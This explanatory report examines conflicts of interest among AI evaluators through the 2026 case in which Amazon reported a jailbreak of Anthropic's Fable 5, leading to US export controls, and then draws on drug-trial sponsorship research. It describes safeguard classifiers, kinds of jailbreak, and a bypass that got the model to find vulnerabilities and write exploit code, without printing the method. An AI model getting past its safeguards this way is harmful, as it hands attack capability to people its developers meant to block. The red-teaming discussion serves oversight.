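# Managing conflicts of interest when competitors, cloud hosts or investors evaluate frontier AI models

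## How a report from Amazon led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5

Advanced artificial intelligence systems are tested by the companies that build them, government institutes, specialist contractors and other technology companies. Some of these other technology companies compete with the builder, run its systems on their own servers or own part of it. A company in that position often has the skill and access to find a dangerous flaw, but it may also gain or lose money when a regulator acts on what it reports. Managing conflicts of interest in AI evaluation means using what such companies find without letting their financial interests determine the response.

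In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, one day after Amazon's chief executive warned officials about one of them. Amazon is among Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide, and Fable 5, the one open to the general public, stayed off for nearly three weeks.

### Terms

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models available at the time. A rival sells a competing model. A host is a cloud company that runs another company's model on its servers and sells access to it. Rivals, hosts and investors are all interested parties because they stand to gain or lose money from what a regulator does about the model. One company can be several of these at once.

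A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's own account of the affair, lists several for the model. Anthropic trained it to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of abuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when a request or reply looks harmful. As a safety margin, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many exchanges that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

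A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to all jailbreaks.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, such as how well it finds security holes in software. Others attack the model's safeguards to see whether they hold, which the industry calls red-teaming. A finding is a claim that results from an evaluation, together with the tests behind it. A finding about a jailbreak claims both that a safeguard failed and that the failure gave the user something dangerous. Most of the argument over Fable 5 was about the second claim.

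A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could distort a judgement that is meant to serve another purpose. For example, a doctor choosing a drug has a primary duty to the patient and a secondary interest in any fee from the drug's manufacturer. The conflict exists if the fee could influence the choice, whether or not it does, so saying that someone has a conflict does not accuse them of wrongdoing. A company that tests an AI model for a government has a primary duty to report its findings accurately and a secondary interest in how the government's reaction affects its own business.

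The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal government's main office for testing frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. CAISI works with developers by voluntary agreement, often before a model is released, and does not license models. The power the government used against Anthropic belongs to another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

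### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it, to defend software against attack. Fable 5 was for everybody else. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

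An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Accounts differ on whether the government cleared Fable 5. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the government gave explicit approval, while administration officials said the company had failed to "honor" the order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic made the weaker claim that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and the government did not object. If somebody later complains about a model, a developer who can point only to a lack of objection is in a much weaker position than one with explicit approval.

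The complaint came within two days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction based on accounts from more than half a dozen people involved, reports that Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger that AI-assisted attacks pose to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. This account comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, and other accounts make Amazon look more like a complainant.

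At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story published by Arab News, likewise put Jassy "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns and named no others. Neither outlet reported whether any of these other companies had tested Fable 5 or competes with Anthropic. The six companies' concerns would be strong evidence if each had found the problem independently, but would amount to a single piece of evidence if they were all passing on one report.

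Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met on Friday 12 June to discuss the model. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to unnamed officials cited by Cai and Haslett (2026) in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, published by Politico. Officials said they heard that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unavailable, but an Anthropic spokesperson called the claim "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and fifteen minutes. Over three calls with roughly half a dozen senior officials, Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a broad jailbreak. Officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily, but he did not.

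Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both models under export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide them anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, and faced penalties if it did not comply. US rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as a "deemed export", even within the United States, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

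Some early coverage treated the worldwide shutdown as Anthropic's choice. But in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

The legal instrument helps to explain the speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, described it to a House committee in July as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company about extra licence requirements. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications but did not have to approve this letter, and Kessler confirmed that no interagency review took place (S&P Global, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground"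 because Congress and the agencies had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI services.

### The return of the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place, but later resumed. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already fixed the problem, but both CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more changes. Herrera and Nolan found that Amazon had stepped back from the negotiations by this time, though Anthropic says it went through the report and the evidence with both Amazon and the government.

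On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

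Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often than the old one did. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to notify it promptly of significant jailbreaks. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with partners including Amazon.

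### What the parties dispute

Accounts differ on whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because someone asked. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had earlier run the administration's AI policy, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had been testing Fable and came forward with a jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his post at length. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions instead told Cai and Haslett that Amazon was responding to an administration request for feedback. A day later, Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon* (2026) still called the matter unclear.

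Amazon has done little to clarify this. Its spokesperson said that, for a large cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that the company does not share the details of such discussions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the models for jailbreaks. Anthropic, however, attributes the report to Amazon researchers without qualification. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's call in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that it had taken place.

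The versions may be compatible. Amazon could have tested the model because it was about to offer it to its customers, and officials could then have asked what it thought. But whether officials asked or Amazon volunteered its findings matters for judging the government's conduct as well as Amazon's. Officials either chose to consult a company with a large financial stake in the developer or had to decide how far to trust an unsolicited report from one.

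It is even harder to establish what evidence officials had when Lutnick signed the letter. Amazon shared a report with the administration on Thursday night, according to Axios. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". In July, Kessler insisted that the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress pressed him on who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. The US official in Axios's July account also said the government began tests once it was apparent that the issue needed attention.

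None of these statements gives a date for the tests. About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the letter, which is enough time for specialists to read a report and try a few prompts, but hardly enough for a careful comparison with other models. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence. It had seen a report that it believed to be the basis for the directive, but it had to guess that this was the finding that had led to the loss of its main product. This seems undisputed, since no official has said that the government sent Anthropic the evidence before acting.

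Accounts differ on when the 90-minute deadline began, which affects how much chance Anthropic had to respond. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Herrera and Nolan also place the ultimatum before the letter. The Decoder reports that the letter came first and Anthropic then had 90 minutes to comply. In the first account, the deadline expired at about 2:30 p.m. and almost three hours of argument followed; in the second, it expired shortly before 7 p.m., some three hours before users lost access. The first account has better support because two outlets reported it independently, though both relied on people close to Anthropic. Officials describe the tone of the afternoon differently. Bracy's *The global implications of the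 White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

The most important dispute is over how serious the finding was. Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. It later ran the same tasks on other models and reports that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration. The company concludes that the technique got into the safety margin but not past it. These claims are specific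 enough for an outsider to check, but they come from the party with the most to gain from them.

The administration's case starts from the capabilities of Mythos, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic itself had said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Sacks argued that a bypass opening the way to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An official told Axios that other models did not worry the government in the same way because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it does not matter that a weaker model could match what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, because only Fable 5 has further capabilities that a bypass could expose.

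The strength of that argument depends on whether the jailbreak could have gone further than it did. Anthropic's comparison covers only what the researchers obtained, not what a determined attacker might have obtained by building on their method. But the officials who spoke to the press offered no test in which anyone had built on it. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and it is slightly at odds with the US official's recollection that CAISI had rejected the first repairs.

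One person outside the companies and the government, Katie Moussouris, read the report and wrote about it. She runs Luta Security, which specialises in handling vulnerability reports, helped to write the international standards on disclosing software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes a test on software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work of the kind that security teams need from it every day, and the episode was not a bypass.

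Her credentials are strong. The administration reportedly viewed the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on her technical points. Still, Anthropic picked her, and she saw the paper on Anthropic's terms. She also goes further than Anthropic, which accepts that the technique got past a block it had deliberately put in place. She predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. Two weeks later Anthropic had blocked the technique almost completely, but the fix also caused false alarms. This supports her warning about weakening the model more than her doubt that the behaviour could be fixed.

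Many of Moussouris's colleagues agreed with her. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos had talked to technical staff involved in the affair and said that the flaw did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. However, Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their letter is good evidence of what security professionals think about restricting such tools but weak evidence about what Amazon found.

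### Other pressures on the decision

The administration already had several reasons to distrust Anthropic when it received Amazon's report. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had demanded a contract that let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business before. Anthropic sued. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) suggests that relations were improving by April. Sacks and a White House official denied that the dispute had anything to do with the export controls. But other officials largely blamed Anthropic's attitude when they explained the decision to reporters. They said the company had been dismissive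 and had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that it might have avoided the controls by pausing access when they asked.

The administration had a separate grievance about access to Mythos. Project Glasswing began in April with 12 partners, including Amazon, and then added about 40 US companies. Anthropic next gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic later disclosed about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over that company's access about two weeks before the shutdown; a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic withdrew the access without any such threat. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, published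 by Semafor, that officials acted in June partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody from the White House raised this during the talks about the jailbreak.

Much of the detail about the access list comes from the Washington Post. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that the Post's story made Amazon's report look like the last straw rather than the cause. The ownership is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. Axios and Semafor provide some, since both had described the worry about Chinese access using their own sources.

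According to the Post, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency had its own reason for alarm. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner disclosed that its head, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise, according to TechSpot, which cited a report in The Economist. Jassy spoke to Bessent also on 11 June.

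Amazon's report looks like the trigger, but it probably would not have been enough on its own. Officials had already threatened the measure, and one powerful agency already wanted it. The report gave them an occasion to act, and it came from a company they could describe as a friend of Anthropic's. Officials who are already inclined to act will accept weaker evidence, and a company that understands Washington will usually know when they are so inclined. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, but thought it almost certain that he knew of the tension.

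### The question for regulators

CEPA, a policy institute that works on transatlantic affairs, objected that the government had reviewed the model before launch and then disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. But Amazon still had good reason to report what it found. Its researchers had identified a gap that remained after thousands of hours of earlier testing, and Anthropic thought the gap worth closing. If the same method had exposed something more serious, a day's delay might have been too long, and a company with Amazon's access might have been the only one able to notice the problem.

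The stakes have risen since then. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, which means that a few calls to the right officials can threaten a developer's main product. Should companies be able to trigger such action when they stand to gain or lose from it, and if so, on what terms?

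## Which way a tester's commercial interests push

A regulator that receives a finding from a party with a conflict of interest needs to know which outcome the party would prefer, and the existence of the conflict doesn't show this. As an investor in Anthropic, for example, Amazon stood to lose from the company's troubles, but as a seller of competing models it stood to gain from them.

The simplest tool is a list that records what each of the tester's interests is worth, what would happen to it if the regulator withdrew the model, and who inside the company would be affected. It helps to fill in the list again for a milder outcome, such as a quiet fix by the developer, because some interests benefit the tester only if the regulator acts.

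### Kinds of interested party

A rival gains customers when a competing model goes offline but gains very little from a quiet fix. It therefore has an incentive to exaggerate a flaw and report it to the regulator instead of the developer. It can also time its report for when bad news would hurt the developer most, such as before a public share sale. Anthropic was preparing for one when Fable 5 went offline, the Miami Herald noted. A rival's main advantage is skill, since people who have built a similar model know where safeguards tend to fail. Its access is usually no better than a paying customer's. A rival does have a reason for restraint, because its own models may have the same weakness. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by GeekWire, that the standard applied to Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to everyone.

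A host loses fees when customers drop a model it sells, which tempts it to stay silent about the model's problems. Cloud marketplaces bill the customer, collect the payment and pass on the rest after deducting their fee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). But the customer may buy a replacement from the same host, which may come out ahead if the replacement is its own model. Hosts also see information that outsiders do not. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and might learn enough about its operations to help their competing products, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

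An investor's stake loses value if it reports a problem, so it too has a reason to stay silent, or at least to wait until a funding round has closed. However, an investor about to buy more shares has some reason to want the price to fall first. Investors may also be able to raise concerns with management privately. TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor* reports that Amazon has a contractual right to consult Anthropic's management and raise concerns about significant business issues, though this is a weak source for a contract term. But Amazon does not have a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no vote. An investor without a vote can complain to the developer but cannot overrule it, so a regulator is more useful to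 that investor.

Security firms know how real attackers work, and they sell that expertise, so a dramatic finding is good advertising. This gives them a reason to exaggerate how new or dangerous a flaw is and to publish while the press is interested, and little reason to publish a test that found nothing. Many of them also use frontier models in their daily work, which gives them a reason to play down flaws that could get a model withdrawn. The nearly 150 security leaders who asked the government to restore Fable 5 were giving a professional opinion, but they were also defending a tool they use.

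Customers want to keep access to the models they rely on. The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) reports that banks and government agencies used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and lost it in the shutdown. A customer that finds a flaw may therefore say nothing until it has a replacement ready. Evaluators then lose useful evidence, because customers see the model working on real data inside real systems, which laboratory tests rarely reproduce.

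### Net exposure

For a company that belongs to several of these groups, net exposure is what remains after adding up all the gains and losses it would have if the regulator acted. Take an invented host that owns part of a developer, sells access to its model and also sells a model of its own:

| Interest | Change if the regulator withdraws the model | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion stake in the developer | 5% fall: −$2.0 billion | Head office and shareholders |
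| Fees for selling the developer's model | −$0.3 billion | Cloud sales unit |
| Sales of the host's own model | +$0.5 billion | Model-building unit |
| Net exposure | −$1.8 billion | The company as a whole |

On these figures the company would rather the regulator did nothing, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 5% fall in the value of its stake. If investors expected a short interruption and the stake fell by only half a percent, the company would lose $0.2 billion on it and the three items would cancel out exactly. A regulator should therefore ask for the assumptions as well as the total, and recalculate the total with a few different ones.

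The last column matters at least as much. If the model-building unit ran the test and its staff earned bonuses tied to sales of the host's own model, they would share in the $0.5 billion gain and might never notice the $2.0 billion loss, which appears in accounts they have no part in. Some people also choose the tests, others write up the results, and somebody senior decides whether to send them to a regulator. The company total is a fair guide to the senior person's decision, because that person usually answers for the whole business, but it is a poor guide to how the tests are chosen and the results written up.

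Cross-ownership, where one company holds stakes in several competing developers, can also change the total. If the hypothetical host also had $30 billion in a competing developer, and that stake rose 6% on the news, the $1.8 billion gain would cancel its net loss.

Such holdings are now normal. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude models, yet Google held 13.4% of Anthropic when the company went public in November 2026, a stake Lichtenberg valued at about $147 billion. In the spring, Fortune (2026) had reported that about $28.7 billion of the $62.6 billion quarterly profit of Alphabet, Google's parent, came from revaluing stakes in private companies, primarily Anthropic. Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI and 20% of OpenAI's revenue under terms of October 2025, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in the private sale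 that accompanied the public offering. According to the newsletter The State of AI, Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay a rival, SpaceX, which sells the Grok models, about $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity.

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" all at once, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". A regulator can therefore learn almost nothing from the label "rival" or "investor" on a submission without the financial figures.

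### Amazon's position

Amazon's largest interest in June was its stake. In its last valuation before the report, on 31 March 2026, Amazon recorded $32.0 billion of preferred stock and $42.2 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes both figures from Amazon's filing. A 5% fall in the $74.2 billion total would have meant a paper loss of about $3.7 billion.

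Amazon's cloud business was better protected. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon Web Services (AWS) between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages $11 billion a year, and only a collapse of Anthropic would reduce it, not the withdrawal of one model for a few weeks.

Amazon lost some fees because its platform had to stop offering the two models. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and 48% of it came through cloud marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). At that average rate, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together sold about $0.8 billion of Anthropic's services in a period as long as the shutdown. Their fees are a fraction of that sum, and Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. Amazon's lost fees were therefore small compared with even a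 modest fall in the value of its stake.

Amazon's own Nova models and its interest in OpenAI are on the other side of the list. Amazon reports its cloud arm as a single business, with sales of $46.0 billion and operating income of $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon (2026)), so outsiders cannot see what Nova earns. Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. It also became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a service for running teams of AI agents. Jassy told CNBC that he expected OpenAI to be one of the "very big winners".

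Amazon's first $15 billion in OpenAI would have had to gain about 25% to offset a $3.7 billion loss on Anthropic, or the full $50 billion about 7%. Losing one competing model for a few weeks was unlikely to raise OpenAI's value by 25%. Amazon as a whole therefore probably stood to lose from the withdrawal, unless Nova's sales were much higher than outsiders have reason to think.

Gizmodo, relaying the Wall Street Journal, described the people who ran the test as Jassy's security researchers. Amazon has not said which unit they belong to, or whether anyone who works on Nova saw the results before the government did. If they were a security team with no sales targets, their main interest was in having a finding to show. But Jassy decided to approach the government, and he is responsible for all of Amazon, including its stake in Anthropic.

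The figures have since changed considerably. At the offering price of $83 a share, Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic was worth about $161 billion, and converting all its notes would add about $128 billion, according to Lichtenberg. A 5% fall in the share price would now cost Amazon more than $14 billion on the combined holding. Amazon's fees from Claude may have become easier to replace. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years, with most companies using several, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October call with investors. By the time of that call, Bedrock, the service through which AWS sells models, offered Claude alongside models from OpenAI, SpaceX and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, so AWS could lose one model and still keep the customer.

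### Reports against one's own interest

Axios asked in June why Amazon would do such damage to a company in which it is a major investor. One answer is that Amazon believed what it was reporting. Sacks, who called the source "highly credible", seems to have reasoned similarly. American courts apply similar reasoning under Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets them admit an unavailable witness's out-of-court statement if it was so contrary to the witness's financial interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it to be true.

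Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a host with a large stake in the developer would report a serious flaw 50% of the time when one exists and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when none does. A report from the host would then multiply the odds of a serious flaw by ten. A rival might report a real flaw 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 30% of the time, so its report would only triple the odds. However, if the rival tests the model and reports nothing, the odds fall to a seventh of what they were, whereas the host's silence only about halves them. Regulators pay attention to complaints, but a rival's silence after thorough testing is also quite good evidence that a model is sound.

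All of this assumes that the report hurt Amazon commercially and that Amazon knew it would. Nobody has established that Jassy expected export controls. If he expected officials to speak privately to Anthropic, he was risking very little. The Miami Herald argued that a single incident put neither Amazon's investment nor Anthropic's computing commitment at risk, and later events support this. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, and its public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion.

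Amazon's stake in Anthropic can substantially affect its profits, which weakens a different doubt that Gizmodo raised, that the investment was tiny compared with Amazon's market value. Between January and September 2026, Amazon gained $62.9 billion from its holdings in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg, while its net income for the third quarter was $20.7 billion. Executives whom shareholders judge on profits would notice a fall in the stake's value.

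A more serious difficulty is that a report can harm one of a tester's interests and serve another. Amazon sells cloud services to the government, so it has reason to want officials to trust it. It was also selling Fable 5, and would have shared the blame if an attacker had used a flaw that it knew about and had not disclosed. The Miami Herald added that if a cloud company can bring about export controls by calling the Treasury secretary, it has new leverage over every developer that depends on it. None of these benefits appears in a table of stakes and fees, and any of them could outweigh a paper loss that Amazon expected to recover.

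Even a sincere report can be mistaken. Andrew Morris, who founded the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Amazon's report showed Fable 5 could find bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information". The dispute was over how much harm the results made possible, and Anthropic never claimed that Amazon's researchers had invented them. Amazon's stake makes invention unlikely, but a tester's willingness to lose money has almost no bearing on how dangerous its findings are.

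### Evaluators that acquire an interest

Professional evaluators can start with few commercial ties and acquire more later. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who rely on continuing demand from AI companies have a reason to assess models favourably to keep their customers. This incentive towards leniency is the opposite of a competitor's.

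Scale AI sells training data to developers and also publishes rankings of their models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) argued that a company in this double role has an incentive to design tests that suit its data customers, and that it could favour those customers unintentionally if the same people write the training answers and later judge the models. In their small simulation, which used AI models in place of human judges, one model won 51% of its comparisons when the judge was the one whose answers had trained it and 39% when it was the other judge.

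In 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Scale had reason to please every developer, but it was now part-owned by a company that competed with most of them. Scale's access to customers' information also became a worry, because a supplier of training data learns what its customers are trying to teach their models. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale soon afterwards.

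FrontierMath involved a commercial interest from early on, but the public did not know about it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built to measure how well models reason. OpenAI commissioned and paid for it, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its o3 model. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and later conceded that it should have been more open, including with the mathematicians who wrote them. The score may have been sound, but people who took it as an independent result did not know about OpenAI's funding and access.

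In 2026 the largest changes in commercial interests were among the cloud hosts. Amazon invested another $10 billion in Anthropic in the second quarter, when its researchers also tested Fable 5. That brought its total investment to $18 billion, and it could still add $15 billion more. If Amazon had disclosed the value of its interest in Anthropic in March and never updated it, the disclosed figure would have been about a quarter of what the interest was worth by November.

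## How much a stake in the result changes what testers report

A regulator needs some idea of how much a tester's interests affect what it reports, as well as in which direction. Medicine has the best measurements, because drug companies, their competitors and independent researchers have spent decades testing the same products and publishing the results. Finance has rougher evidence from activist short sellers, who bet that a company's shares will fall and then publish accusations against it.

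### Drug trials

The broadest survey is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors. It covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that the product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-funded studies did.

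The reviewers also found little evidence that the company-funded studies used weaker methods. These studies did as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which drug. Cochrane therefore attributes the favourable results to biases that standard quality checks do not detect. A regulator who asks only whether an interested party's test was technically competent would probably miss these biases too. In the company-funded studies, the written conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often than in the others.

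Companies may pay for trials of their most promising drugs, so these ratios do not prove that money changed the results. That explanation is weaker for trials that compare two companies' drugs directly, because the two cannot each be better than the other. Heres and colleagues collected such trials of newer antipsychotics for *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). They hid the drugs' names and doses in the abstracts and asked two doctors, who did not know the sponsors, which drug had come out ahead. The sponsor's drug won in 27 of 30 abstracts, and in 19 of the 21 that had passed peer review. Bioethics Today reports that Eli Lilly's Zyprexa beat Janssen's Risperdal in all five trials that Lilly paid for, while Risperdal won three of the four that Janssen paid for.

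*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), the most careful estimate of the size of the effect, used 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics to compare results for the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth alone funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. For paroxetine, another antidepressant, trials involving the manufacturer found that 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer, the gap was 2 points.

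Across all the pairs, a drug did better by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread) when its manufacturer was involved. That is about half the average advantage of a drug over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial, which was 0.35. The effect of the manufacturer's involvement falls to 0.14 after an adjustment for how long the drug had been on the market, and to 0.10 if larger trials count for more. For antipsychotics alone, where Heres and colleagues had found a striking pattern, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although Oostrom had far fewer of those trials. She also could not randomise who paid for a trial, the way economists randomised who paid for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

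When she compared company-funded trials with independent ones, sponsorship added 39% to a drug's average advantage. It added 83% when she compared only company-funded trials, a comparison especially relevant to rivals because it often set one manufacturer's trials against its competitor's. The larger figure makes sense, because a competitor wants the opposite result, while an independent researcher has no reason to favour either drug. But both estimates are imprecise, and the true difference could be small or nil.

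The sponsorship effect shrank after 2005. From July of that year, leading medical journals refused to publish a new trial unless its organisers had registered it before enrolling patients, so that outsiders would know the trial existed even if its results never appeared. Oostrom found an effect of 0.22 standard deviations before the change and about 0.07 after it, a fall of 70%. The effect disappeared among trials with a registration number, but these made up only 12% of her sample. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring companies to report results, and journals were becoming stricter in other ways.

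*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures probably exaggerate the bias, because companies tend to drop weak drugs before running large trials and successful trials are cited more often than failed ones.

### Bias without false data

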